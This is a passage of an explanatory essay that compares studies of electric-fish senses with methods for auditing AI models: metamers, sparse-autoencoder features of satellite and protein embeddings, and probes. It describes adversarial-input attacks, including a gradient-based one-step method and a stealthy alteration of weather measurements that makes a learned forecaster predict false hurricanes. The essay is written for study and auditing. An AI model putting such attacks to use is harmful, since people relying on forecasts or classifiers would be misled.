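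Another mormyrid pathway is simpler. One type of receptor responds both to the fish's own pulses and to those of other fish, but each command to produce a pulse briefly blocks these receptors' signals in the hindbrain. Cells further along the pathway therefore respond only to other fish's pulses. Someone who recorded only from the receptors could not predict this.

Skates cancel the electrical effects of their own breathing much as mormyrids cancel the effects of their own pulses. But the jamming avoidance response works without any copy of the command, even in *Gymnarchus*, a relative of the mormyrids. So experimenters have to test in each case whether an internal prediction affects what a cell encodes.

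### An unusually convenient reflex

Jamming avoidance was better suited than most behaviours to this strategy of working from behaviour back to neurons. The output is a single number, the discharge frequency, which an experimenter can measure to a fraction of a hertz. The variable that matters is either positive or negative, and each sign produces one response. Watanabe and Takeda were struck by how regular the behaviour was, and took this as a hint that the part of the brain responsible had little flexibility. The reflex also survives paralysis, so an experimenter can record from a single cell while checking that the fish still responds correctly.

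Few other systems offer all of this. Robins' headings vary so much that experimenters have to average them over many tests, and a paralysed robin has no heading. An AI model is easier to record from than any fish, but it may have no equivalent of the pacemaker. The 64 numbers in an AlphaEarth embedding can be used for many tasks, so an auditor who wants to work backwards must first choose one.

The reflex may also be less regular in the wild than in a tank. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* reports that some free-swimming *Eigenmannia* unexpectedly kept their frequencies close together for sustained periods. In the laboratory, experimenters usually hold the fish in a tube and imitate a neighbour with electrodes. The field observations don't undermine the account of how the fish determines which way to shift its frequency, but that account doesn't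 explain why a free fish sometimes doesn't shift.

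## Misrepresentation: using predicted errors to find out what is represented

Many things encode a property without representing it. The width of a tree's rings varies with rainfall, so a botanist can estimate past rainfall from them. But if insects stunt a tree in a wet summer, the narrow ring that results is not an error. A fuel gauge that points to half full when the tank is empty is wrong, because drivers use it to tell how much fuel is left. Many philosophers therefore hold that a state represents a property only if it can misrepresent that property.

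This condition also gives experimenters a test. An animal has to judge most properties indirectly, using a rule that usually fails in some cases, so a hypothesis about the rule predicts particular mistakes. Suppose people judge the distance of a car at night by the gap between its headlights. They should then think a narrow car is further away than it is. If they go by brightness instead, dirty headlights should mislead them and narrow cars should not. Both hypotheses fit correct judgements of ordinary cars, but experimenters can use the mistakes to distinguish between them.

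### Whose mistake?

The main objection is that what the experimenter counts as an error may not be an error by the animal's standard. The philosopher Fred Dretske's 1986 essay *Misrepresentation* discusses an example. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere they swim north along the field lines, which slope downwards and so lead them away from the surface water, whose oxygen is poisonous to them. Someone with a bar magnet can make them swim up to the surface and die. The bacteria have made a mistake if their magnets represent the way to oxygen-free water, but not if the magnets represent only the direction of the local field, which the bar magnet really did change.

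The usual reply is that the standard comes from what the state does for the organism, since the bacteria need to avoid oxygen but don't need to detect magnetism. Dretske doubted that this settled the matter for an organism with only one way of finding deep water. He thought the case for misrepresentation was stronger when an animal has several routes to the same information and can learn new ones. If the animal changes the cues it relies on but keeps tracking the same thing, it more plausibly represents that thing than any one of the cues.

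Experimenters can use predicted mistakes without settling this dispute, because the behaviour is evidence about which variable guides it, whether or not it counts as a mistake. The dispute matters when they claim that the animal represents something beyond that variable.

### The electric image of an object

In 1998 Gerhard von der Emde and colleagues used a predicted mistake to study how the elephantnose fish judges distance from the electric images that objects cast on its skin. A good conductor, such as a metal ball, draws current towards itself, making the signal stronger in the middle of the image and slightly weaker around the rim. A stone or a plastic ball has the opposite effect.

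The image's position on the skin depends on the object's direction, but its strength is a poor guide to distance. According to Benda (2020), in *The Physics of Electrosensory Worlds*, doubling the radius of a small sphere makes its image eight times as strong, and doubling its distance when it is close to the fish makes the image about sixteen times weaker. A metal sphere has twice the effect of a plastic one of the same size, in the opposite direction. A weak image could therefore come from an object that is far away, small, or about as conductive as the water. The width of the image increases with distance, but for larger objects it also increases with size.

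Von der Emde and colleagues measured the images of many objects and found that one quantity, the ratio of the image's maximal slope to its maximal amplitude, depended on distance and, for most objects, on nothing else. The amplitude is the height of the central peak. The slope is how steeply the signal changes along the skin, measured on the side of the image towards the fish's head.

The physics of small objects suggests why the ratio works. Size and material scale every part of the image equally, so dividing the slope by the amplitude cancels their effect. Distance also blurs the image, much as the edge of a shadow blurs when an object moves away from a wall. A blurrier image has a shallower slope relative to its amplitude, so the ratio falls with distance.

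The following example uses a simplified image in which the signal rises linearly from zero to its peak over a length of skin equal to the object's distance. The amplitudes are invented, but they follow the rules for size and distance above.

| Object | Distance | Amplitude | Slope | Slope ÷ amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cube | 2 cm | 1% | 0.5% per cm | 0.5 per cm |
| Cube with twice the volume | 2 cm | 2% | 1% per cm | 0.5 per cm |
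| Small cube | 4 cm | 0.0625% | 0.0156% per cm | 0.25 per cm |
| Cube with 16 times the volume | 4 cm | 1% | 0.25% per cm | 0.25 per cm |

The first and last cubes have equally strong images, so a fish that judged distance by strength would place them equally far away. Their ratios differ by a factor of two, and so do their distances. In this simplified case, the distance is 1 divided by the ratio.

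### The sphere illusion

Spheres had smaller ratios than other objects at the same distance. Warren (2021) reports in *Information Is Where You Find It* that a metal sphere 3 centimetres away had the same ratio as a cube 4.5 centimetres away. Von der Emde and colleagues therefore predicted that a fish relying on the ratio would judge spheres to be further away than they were.

To test this, the experimenters placed an object behind each of two gates and trained a fish to swim through the gate whose object was further away. Warren says the fish was trained to choose the nearer object, but Schwarz and von der Emde (2001), in *Distance discrimination during active electrolocation in the weakly electric fish Gnathonemus petersii*, confirm that it learned to choose the further one. The predicted illusion is the same under either rule.

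Suppose a metal sphere is 3 centimetres behind one gate and a cube is 4 centimetres behind the other. The cube is further away, so its gate is the correct choice. A fish that relies on the ratio should treat the sphere as if it were at 4.5 centimetres and choose the wrong gate. If the experimenter moves the cube back to 5 centimetres, the fish should switch to the cube. Warren reports that when fish compared a metal sphere with metal or plastic cubes of various sizes, their choices shifted by the predicted 1.5 centimetres.

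The fish's correct judgments of distance for other objects were already evidence against image strength as the cue, but they would fit any rule that usually gets distance right, including rules nobody has thought of. Far fewer rules would also misjudge spheres in this direction and by this amount. The illusion still doesn't single out the ratio, because a different measure of blur might misjudge spheres in the same way. Ten years later, in *Electric imaging through active electrolocation* (2008), Engelmann, Bacelo and colleagues, including von der Emde, called it "likely" that the fish use the ratio.

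*Mormyrid fish as models for investigating sensory‐motor integration* describes another possible cue, available to a moving fish. As the fish swims past an object, the signal at each receptor rises and falls, and the steepness of this change relative to its peak also depends on distance. This cue requires only a single receptor and is less ambiguous than the ratio from a still image. To find out which cue a fish relies on, experimenters would need an object for which the two cues lead to different mistakes.

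Schwarz and von der Emde tested four fish with more kinds of object. The fish judged hollow, water-filled cubes and spheres to be farther away than solid or more angular objects at the same distance. With further training, the fish learned to compensate and the mistakes disappeared. Someone who tested only well-trained fish would have found no illusion, and could have wrongly concluded that the fish did not use the ratio.

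This learning is also relevant to Dretske's question. Training presumably didn't change the image that an object cast at a given distance, so the fish must have begun to use some further cue, or to interpret the ratio differently for certain objects. They still judged distance, but in a new way, which suggests that they represent distance rather than just the ratio. However, the experimenters decided which choices were correct, so the fish may only have learned which gate to choose for particular pairs of objects.

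### Size or material?

Warren concludes more generally that the electric image is ambiguous only if one ignores the fish's habitat. Perfect metal spheres are rare in African rivers, so the ratio is a reliable guide to distance there. He suggests that a fish could work out an object's size from its distance and the width of its image, and then work out its electrical resistance from the strength of the image.

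Benda's physics implies that this can't work for small spheres, because their size and conductivity have the same effect on the image. The strength of the image is proportional to

R³ × (k − 1) ÷ (k + 2)

where R is the sphere's radius and k is its conductivity divided by that of the water. If a sphere has a radius of 10 millimetres and is four times as conductive as the water, the formula gives 1,000 × 3 ÷ 6, or 500. For metal, k is so large that the fraction is almost exactly 1, so a metal sphere with a radius of 7.9 millimetres also gives about 500. At the same distance, the two images should be practically identical.

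Benda therefore expects fish to confuse a less conductive object with a smaller one. If a motionless fish could tell these two spheres apart by its electric sense, it would have to be using something the formula leaves out.

### Capacitors that pass for food

It's easier to decide whether a fish has made a mistake when it is identifying food. Living things store a little electric charge, so they change the shape of the fish's electric pulse as well as its strength. Gottwald, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Electric-Color Sensing in Weakly Electric Fish Suggests Color Perception*, call the ratio of these two changes "electric colour". They measured it for animals and plants and found that it hardly varied with an object's size or distance. Midge larvae, the main food of the elephantnose fish, had an electric colour distinct from that of other insect larvae.

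If fish recognise larvae by electric colour, they should try to eat anything with the same electric colour. Gottwald and colleagues offered five fish small electronic components, which don't smell like larvae. The fish sucked in 60–75% of the capacitors that matched midge larvae, compared with 93–100% of real midge larvae. They took 25–38% of the resistors that matched other insect larvae, which they eat less often, and none of the plastic or carbon particles, which had no electric colour.

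The fish uses electric colour to decide what to eat, and a capacitor is not food, so by that standard the fish made a mistake, even if it detected the electric colour correctly. The difference in its responses to capacitors and real larvae suggests that other cues, such as smell, also play a part.

The fish also took a few pieces of plant stem, mostly large ones buried deep or small ones near the surface. Gottwald and colleagues suggest that the electric colour of these stems was close to that of midge larvae. This explanation fits the hypothesis, but they proposed it after seeing the mistakes, so it is weaker evidence than the capacitors.

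### A neighbour at twice the frequency

Confusions can also reveal what a sense discards. In the jamming avoidance response, an electric fish shifts its frequency away from a neighbour's. Earlier recordings from *Apteronotus* suggested that its amplitude-coding receptors hardly respond once the two frequencies differ by about 250 Hz. Barayeu and colleagues recorded from 40 of these receptors over a much wider range and found that strong, slow responses returned whenever the other signal came close to a whole multiple of the fish's own frequency.

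Suppose a fish discharges at 800 Hz and a receptor reads a neighbour's signal once at each peak of the fish's own wave, every 1.25 milliseconds. Between readings, a neighbour at 795 Hz completes 0.99375 of a cycle and one at 1,595 Hz completes 1.99375 cycles. Both are 1/160 of a cycle short of a whole number, so the two neighbours produce identical readings, which rise and fall five times a second. The readings reflect only the fraction of a cycle completed, so the number of whole cycles is lost.

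If the fish has only this information, it should react the same way to a signal near twice its own frequency as to one near its own frequency. Barayeu and colleagues tested five fish with signals 5 Hz below one, two, three, four and five times their own frequency. All five fish raised their frequency in response to the first three signals. None responded to the fourth, and some raised their frequency by less than 1 Hz in response to the fifth.

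Simple readings at each peak would cause the same confusion at every multiple of the fish's frequency, so the lack of response at four times that frequency is evidence against them. Barayeu and colleagues explain the pattern with a different calculation, which removes the negative half of the combined wave, cubes what is left and then smooths it. Removing the negative half is enough to produce a slow signal near one and three times the fish's frequency, but not near two. Cubing adds a slow signal near two times the frequency, but none near four.

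This calculation fitted the receptors' responses best and roughly predicted how far the fish shifted their frequencies. It was wrong about very low frequencies, where it predicted the largest slow signal but only one fish responded noticeably. Something outside the calculation must keep the other fish from responding.

These confusions are not necessarily mistakes. If the receptors' activity represents the neighbour's frequency, it is wrong about a neighbour at 1,595 Hz. But a signal at 1,595 Hz does make the receptors' activity rise and fall slowly, which could mask nearby objects just as an ordinary beat does. Shifting its own frequency is then a good remedy for the fish. If it goes from 800 to 803 Hz, the activity rises and falls 11 times a second instead of 5. With a neighbour at 795 Hz, the same shift raises the rate from 5 to 8. The experiment shows what these receptors discard, whether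 or not the fish is wrong about anything. It doesn't show whether the fish can distinguish the two signals in some other way.

### Model metamers

Metamers are lights that differ physically but look identical, and Warren uses the same word for the sphere and the cube that the fish confuses. A model metamer is an input that differs from another input but produces nearly the same internal activity in an AI model.

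Jenelle Feather and colleagues introduced the method in 2019 and applied it to many models of vision and hearing in 2023. They began with random noise and adjusted it until the activity in one layer of a network matched the activity for a natural image or sound. The network then classified the adjusted noise, called a metamer, as it had classified the original. People usually couldn't recognise metamers that matched a network's later layers, and other networks often couldn't either. The later layers had evidently discarded differences that people notice, and different networks had discarded different information.

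Feather and colleagues could use people as the standard because the inputs were pictures and sounds. If a network ignored only what people ignore, people should have been able to recognise its metamers. Human judgement is much less useful for auditing a model of radar or weather, because nobody can tell by eye whether two atmospheres are equivalent. The auditor needs another standard, such as a physical simulation or measurements on the ground.

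An auditor can also construct a likely metamer from a hypothesis, as von der Emde and colleagues did with the sphere. Suppose a satellite model's flood score seems to depend on the difference between the green and near-infrared light that a surface reflects, divided by their sum. Dark water that reflects 6% of the green and 4% of the near-infrared has a value of 0.2, and so does old snow that reflects 90% and 60%. If the hypothesis is right, the model should mistake that snow for flood water, though it may not if it also uses brightness.

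### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make image classifiers misidentify photographs. They searched for these changes by using each classifier's calculations to work out which way to alter each pixel.

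Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained in 2014 how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01, each change adds 0.0001 to the score, and together they add 1. Goodfellow and colleagues used this reasoning to construct adversarial images in one step, so their explanation did predict errors.

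These errors raise Dretske's question again. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered images so that a classifier would put them in the wrong class, then labelled them with that class. To a person, nearly all the labels looked mistaken. Yet a new network trained only on these images did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help to predict the class. The first classifier was wrong about what was in the altered images, but it had been relying on patterns that were informative in its training data, just as the fish's ratio is informative in a river.

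In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025), Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck used the natural noise in weather measurements to define a change "too small to notice", because human perception can't set that threshold for sensor data. They attacked models like GenCast, a learned weather model from Google DeepMind, by altering fewer than 0.1% of the measurements in ways that were statistically indistinguishable from noise. These changes were enough to produce forecasts of hurricanes, heatwaves and heavy rain that were not going to happen.

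A false forecast of this kind shows that the model is vulnerable, but not necessarily that it misrepresents the atmosphere. Small differences in the real atmosphere can also grow into large ones, so the forecast might be a reasonable continuation of the false measurements. An auditor could check by giving the same altered measurements to a physics-based model. If that model produced no hurricane, the learned model would be the more likely source of the error.

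### Predicting an error and searching for one

The sphere experiment is better evidence about representation than most adversarial inputs. Von der Emde and colleagues predicted which object would cause an error and in which direction, and the results could have proved them wrong. An adversarial search that can adjust thousands of numbers will usually find some error, whichever property the model relies on. The auditor then has to work out why the model fails on that input, and several explanations may fit equally well.

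A search is more useful when a hypothesis restricts it. Suppose the hypothesis in the flood example is that the score depends only on the green and near-infrared bands. The auditor could hold those two bands fixed and have a computer search for changes to the other bands that alter the flood score most. The score should not change at all, so a large change would show that the hypothesis is wrong, and the bands that were altered to produce it would suggest what to test next.

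The auditor can calculate how each small change to an object would affect the model's choice, which biologists can't do for a fish. This makes the auditor's search more efficient, as long as it keeps to values that a real surface could produce.

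## Encoding in AI models: reading satellite embeddings without a human eye

A researcher can name a feature of a language model by reading the passages that activate it. If they all mention floods, "floods" is a reasonable first guess. A sparse autoencoder often has tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually leave the reading to another language model. As Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, this second model writes a description of the feature from sample passages, then uses it to predict which words in other passages activate the feature. The more often the predictions are right, the higher the feature's interpretability score.

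An observer can't read a satellite pixel directly, so they have to look up what was at that location on a map someone else made. The names they can give a feature therefore depend on which maps exist and what the mapmakers chose to distinguish. Because of this, Benson and colleagues had to devise new tests when they decomposed AlphaEarth and Tessera embeddings.

### What goes into the embeddings

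Both models get their optical images from the Sentinel-2 satellites and their radar echoes from Sentinel-1, and AlphaEarth adds optical images from Landsat. AlphaEarth treats a year's images of a place as a video, so a pixel's embedding also depends on the pixels around it. During training, the model had to reconstruct other records from the 64 numbers in each embedding, including laser measurements from space, surface temperature, climate data, elevation and labeled maps.

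Tessera processes one pixel at a time. Its training repeatedly picked two random sets of cloud-free dates from the same year and pushed the two embeddings to match. The embedding should therefore describe the pixel's whole year, regardless of which days were clear.

Both models include radar among their inputs, but their embeddings may still encode little that only radar can measure. In *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0*, a survey of models for radar images, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that a model trained mostly on optical data may use radar only as an auxiliary cue.

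### Rewriting an embedding as a few features

Let x be the embedding of one pixel. A sparse autoencoder calculates

z = S(Ex + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

- *E*, the encoder, is a table of weights that turns the 64 numbers in x into 1,024 provisional activations, one for each feature. The constants in *c* shift them up or down.
- *S* sets most of these activations to zero. In the variety called BatchTopK, it keeps the largest ones across a batch of pixels, so that 16 per pixel survive on average.
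- *z* is the list of activations that remains.
- *D*, the decoder, is the dictionary. Each of its 1,024 columns is one feature's direction, a list of 64 numbers.
- *b* is a list of 64 constants, and *x̂* is the reconstructed embedding.

Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimize the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. In the earlier toy example, x was (3, 1, 2) and z was (2, 1, 0, 0, 0), which reconstructed x exactly. If S had kept only the first activation, x̂ would have been (2, 0, 2) and this sum would have been 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

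This calculation uses no maps or labels. Because only a few features can describe each pixel, training pushes each feature to specialise in a recurring pattern. Researchers hope these are patterns a person could name.

### Three tests and a random control

Benson and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 100,000 patches of land, each 640 metres across, and tested them on about 100,000 others. They compared each result with a control they call the frozen-decoder baseline. It is an autoencoder of the same size and sparsity, but its dictionary is 1,024 fixed random directions. Its encoder still learns which directions to use for each pixel.

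*Reconstruction* measures how much of the variation between embeddings is lost when each pixel may use only about 16 features. The score is the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the average embedding. Comparisons are fair only between methods with the same number of active features per pixel, since any method does better with more.

*Spatial scale* measures the distance over which a feature's activation changes. For pixels a distance h apart, Benson and colleagues take half the average squared difference in activation and divide it by the feature's overall variance. The result is near 0 when activations at that distance are similar and near 1 when they are unrelated. The feature's correlation length is the distance at which the result reaches 0.63. It should be short for a feature that represents roads and long for one that represents a climate zone.

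*Agreement with reference maps* uses 14 published maps of properties such as land cover, land use, soils and landforms. Benson and colleagues sorted the maps' classes into 20 concept groups, such as water and cropland. For each feature and class, they calculated the AUROC, which here is the chance that the feature is more active on a random pixel of the class than on a random pixel outside it. A feature matches a group if its AUROC reaches 0.65 for any class in the group, or if it is reliably less active on one of those classes.

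| AlphaEarth | Raw dimensions | Trained dictionary | Random dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation lost with 16 active items | 68% | 2.7% | 22% |
| Median correlation length | 1,240 km | 20–33 km | 23 km |
| Median number of concept groups matched | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Training clearly improved only the reconstruction, where it cut the lost variation to an eighth. Of the trained features, 88% matched at most one group, compared with 89% of those in the random dictionary. The drop from 12 groups to none also overstates how much easier the features are to name. A raw dimension that matches 12 of 20 groups is nearly impossible to name, but only 8% of the trained features matched exactly one group, and the other 80% matched none.

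Sparsity explains most of this. Suppose a feature is active on 30% of water pixels and nowhere else. A random water pixel then has a higher activation than a random non-water pixel 30% of the time and ties with it 70% of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65, which only just passes. But with 16 of 1,024 features active at a time, the average feature is active on only 1.6% of pixels. If forest covered 30% of the land, such a feature could be active on at most about 5% of forest pixels, for an AUROC of 0.53. Most features of a sparse code will therefore match no broad class, whether or not the dictionary was trained.

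A feature can also be specific to a group without detecting it well. From the features that matched each group, Benson and colleagues picked the one that matched the fewest other groups, and they did the same with the raw dimensions. The features identified their own groups less well, with an average AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.84 for the raw dimensions.

### What the random dictionary rules out

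The random dictionary also has features that are active on lakes and inactive elsewhere. Of its features, 234 matched at least one group, compared with 136 of the trained ones. Because its directions came from a random number generator, a match can't show that a feature's direction is one of the model's own units. A map that picks out lakes is therefore not enough evidence to call a feature AlphaEarth's water feature.

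The embedding does still encode water. The random directions are applied to real embeddings, which differ between lakes and fields, so an observer can detect the difference with a random feature as well as with a learned one. The control undermines the stronger claim that the dictionary has found how the model itself divides up the world. That problem matters to an auditor who wants an inventory of what the model encodes, but not to a user who only wants to map lakes.

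Language models have the same problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) introduced the control for these models by holding parts of an autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder, and in many settings the features still got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. The standard score did not reflect that features from random models mostly responded to single words or word fragments, while those from trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers.

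Good reconstruction doesn't prove that a dictionary is right either. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others, and trained four varieties of autoencoder on it. All four explained 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. The AlphaEarth autoencoders explain about 97%, so they may also have recovered a larger share of the directions, but nobody can check this because AlphaEarth's true directions, if it has any, are unknown.

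### Two uses that are not ready

Benson and colleagues tried their features on two practical problems. The first was dividing a broad class, such as woody vegetation, into finer types without labels. They picked three features by hand and looked up the climate of the 2,000 patches where each was most active. For one feature, 80% of the patches had a tropical rainforest climate. For another, 39% were hot and semi-arid, and for the third, 91% were subarctic or continental.

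These may be three parts of the world rather than the three natural types of vegetation they look like. Climate changes smoothly from place to place, so any compact region will have a fairly uniform climate. When Benson and colleagues divided all forest patches by their most active feature, the divisions matched vegetation and biome maps no better than random compact ones did. The random dictionary's best features were even more concentrated in single climate types than the trained ones, at 98–99% against 93–96%. The trained features covered more of each climate type, though. For example, the random dictionary's dry-savanna feature was active only in the Sahel and missed southern Africa, South America and Australia. Only field data could show whether the trained features distinguish kinds of vegetation.

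The other problem was to warn users when a model's predictions are unreliable. A small model trained to predict tree height in one region may fail in another. A common warning sign is that the new pixel's embedding lies far from those of all the training pixels. Benson and colleagues tested whether this distance predicted the size of the errors better when measured in the sparse code or in the raw embedding. On AlphaEarth, the sparse code did better in 77 of 88 tests for tree height but only 41 of 88 for elevation. An untrained random code also beat the raw embedding in 75 of the 88 tree-height tests, so the learned features were not the reason for the gain.

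### Testing a feature by its dates

It is hard to tell from a map of where a feature is active whether the feature encodes a concept or a region. Observing the same place over time helps, because the land can change while the location doesn't. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, used this to test features of the same two products in Iowa, where many fields alternate between maize and soya. Among pixels that switched from maize to soya between 2020 and 2021, the share with an active maize feature fell from 82% to 5%, and the share with an active soya feature rose from 5% to 83%. Both shares hardly changed among pixels that stayed under maize. Features that encoded only location could not have changed with the crop in this way.

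To find features linked to fire, Young and Keshav looked for ones that differed little between burned and unburned ground before a fire, became more active on burned ground in the year after it, and faded by the third year. For California's 2021 Dixie Fire, 32 of 1,024 Tessera features met these criteria. The average activity of those 32 also peaked in the first year after each of three other fires that were not used to select them.

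They repeated this for 3,940 cases of fires, tree felling, storms, landslides, new lakes and crops on six continents. Groups of features chosen using some of these cases gave the expected date for 85% of the remaining disturbances. The worst result was 62% for Australian fires, where random groups of features from the same dictionary scored 37%.

Three European storms provided a sharper test: Xavier in November 2017, Friederike in January 2018 and Vaia in late October 2018. If the features followed the calendar year of the damage, Xavier should appear in 2017 and the other two in 2018. If they followed the first growing season after the damage, Xavier and Friederike should appear in 2018 and Vaia in 2019. The growing-season prediction was right for all 6 areas hit by Xavier, all 23 hit by Friederike and 41 of the 60 hit by Vaia. Xavier and Vaia were the useful cases because, as with the robin's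 compass, the two candidate properties led to different predictions.

This is better evidence for a feature's name than a match with a land-cover map, because the dates could easily have been wrong. But the random groups came from a trained dictionary, so comparing against them doesn't show that the dictionary had to be learned. A random dictionary might also contain 32 directions that follow fires.

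The features could not, however, tell felling from damage by wind or bark beetles, all of which remove the canopy abruptly. The satellites may not receive the information needed to do so, as with vole urine in the ultraviolet. In other cases the information reaches the model but gets lost. Small fires in the southeastern United States, where the undergrowth returns within a year, stood out in Tessera's embeddings but hardly at all in AlphaEarth's, while AlphaEarth separated maize from soya more than twice as widely as Tessera did. Both models learned from largely the same satellites, so an auditor can't infer what an embedding encodes from what the instruments measure. Young and Keshav suggest that the two training methods treat time differently, but they can't confirm this with only two models to compare.

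### What a probe leaves open

A probe trained on burned and unburned pixels could also have mapped the Dixie Fire, without a sparse autoencoder. Its success would show that the embeddings encode whether a pixel burned, but not that the model uses that information.

Young and Keshav trained a probe to find the burned area, then subtracted the 32 fire features from the embeddings. The probe's accuracy fell by 19 percentage points, while removing 32 random features made no measurable difference. Removing the fire features didn't affect probes for slope direction or for trees versus grass. This suggests that the fire probe relied on information in those features. But the researchers built that probe to look for fire, so the result doesn't show whether a user's carbon or crop model, fitted to the same embeddings, depends on them too.

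A probe can also succeed by using information that is only correlated with its target. Some models, called location encoders, produce an embedding from latitude and longitude alone. Young and Keshav point out that anything recovered from such an embedding is a fact about where a place is. A probe might still predict forest from it fairly well, since most forests are where they were last year, but its prediction would not change if someone had just cut one down.

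When a linear probe fails, the result is also ambiguous, because the property may be present in a form the probe can't read. For the electric fish *Eigenmannia*, a rise in amplitude can mean a neighbour with a higher or a lower frequency, depending on the timing. Amplitude and timing together determine the answer, but a linear probe that adds them with fixed weights can't be right for every combination.

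### Proteins and genomes

Researchers who study protein models have a better source of labels. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting missing ones. For many proteins, the Swiss-Prot database records features such as which amino acids bind a metal and which belong to a known domain (a section with its own structure or function).

In *InterPLM* (2024, later published in *Nature Methods*), Simon and Zou used Swiss-Prot protein records to label the features of ESM-2, a small protein model. They trained autoencoders with 10,240 features on each of the model's six layers, which have 320 neurons each. They then compared the features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts on 50,000 proteins, split into two halves, and counted a feature as matching a concept only if it did so in both halves.

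The score was F1, which combines precision P (the share of the feature's active positions that have the label) with recall R (the share of labelled positions that it finds):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

One feature was active on two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain and nowhere else. Its precision was 1, but these domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall was 0.011 and its F1 was 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised recall and F1 to 1. This is a sensible way to handle coarse labels, but it names a feature after a whole domain when the feature may respond to only one small detail of it.

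In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, while no layer had more than 46 matching neurons. The features covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons up to 15. As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model. Hundreds of the new features responded to a single type of amino acid, but none matched any of the biological concepts. The matches therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned from proteins.

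This control scrambles the model, so it doesn't show whether a random dictionary would have done as well on the intact model. *RumiFold* (2026) reports a comparison of that kind for a newer protein model. Swiss-Prot annotations supplied labels for 13.7% of the learned features and 1.1% of those in an untrained dictionary. Learning matters much more here than for AlphaEarth, perhaps partly because an untrained dictionary is easier to beat than one with a trained encoder. The concepts also differ. Nearly any direction in AlphaEarth's embedding separates several broad types of land, whereas a random direction is unlikely to pick out one protein family among thousands.

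A database label can also turn out to be only partly right. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduced a large model of DNA and linked one of its features to prophages, viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a separate benchmark, tested this feature on more genomes. It marked the prophages cleanly in some, but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activity. The feature encodes something related to prophages, but does not reliably identify them.

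### Finding only what is on the list

Whether the labels come from maps or from Swiss-Prot, researchers can find only concepts that someone has already listed. In Simon and Zou's study, Swiss-Prot labels covered fewer than 20% of the features. Some apparent errors were gaps in the database. One feature was strongly active on a protein with no record of a Nudix motif, a short pattern found in every other protein that strongly activated the feature. The scoring counted this as a mistake, but another database confirmed that the protein has the motif.

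A physiologist would make the same mistake by testing nerve cells only with stimuli that people can perceive. Suppose a cell in a hummingbird's brain responds best to ultraviolet mixed with green. If the physiologist has only red, green and blue lamps, the cell responds weakly to green and not at all to red or blue, so the physiologist records it as a poor green detector. Other cells that need ultraviolet to respond appear to do nothing. Every label fits the data, and the physiologist concludes that hummingbirds see roughly what people see, only less well.

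A satellite feature might likewise follow a combination of radar echo and infrared reflectance that changes with soil moisture. On a list of 20 concept groups, it could pass as a mediocre wetland feature or match nothing. Benson and colleagues accept that an unmatched feature may represent a concept missing from their maps, or nothing a reader would name. The 80% without a match could therefore include the most interesting features, the least meaningful ones, and many that are too narrow to match a broad class.

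The matches are also less independent than they appear. Several reference maps use data from the same Sentinel satellites as the embeddings, so a feature and a map can agree because both contain the same error. AlphaEarth was trained partly to reconstruct label maps, which may have produced some of the agreement.

Language models can supply descriptions where databases have none. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* describes how GPT-5 agents annotated all 16,384 features of a protein autoencoder. Simon and Zou checked descriptions of this kind by having a language model use them to predict how active a feature would be on new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.72. This is a real test of a description, but the language model still had to write the description in terms that biologists already use.

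Physiologists can test for senses humans lack by choosing a stimulus from the physics of light rather than from human experience, such as an ultraviolet lamp. An auditor who can run a satellite model could similarly change one radar channel or infrared band at a time and record which features respond, including those without names. Google has released AlphaEarth's embeddings, but outsiders can't run the model on altered images, so they have to look for natural experiments instead, such as two storms ten weeks apart.

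## Causal role in animals: the search for the magnetic receptor

Recording from an animal's brain or training a probe on an embedding can show what a system encodes, but not that the system uses it. If interfering with a part of the system changes the behaviour, that part has a *causal role* in it.

A part can have a causal role without sensing anything. Suppose a visitor presses a doorbell button, the bell rings and a dog barks. The dog responds to the visitor, but the bell would ring without the dog. The bell needs its battery, which is the same whether or not anyone is at the door. It also needs the wire, which carries current only when the visitor presses the button. The button is the only part that turns the pressure of a finger into an electrical signal.

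In research on the magnetic sense, it is easy to confuse three findings that correspond to these parts:

- *Response*: a structure's activity changes when the magnetic field changes, like the dog's barking or the current in the wire.
- *Necessity*: a magnetic behaviour fails without the structure, as the bell fails without its battery or its wire.
- *Being the receptor*: the structure itself turns the magnetic field into a biological signal, as the button does with pressure.

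Robins, pigeons and turtles all use Earth's magnetic field, but biologists still disagree about which cells or molecules detect it, and even about which organ contains them.

### A receptor that could be anywhere

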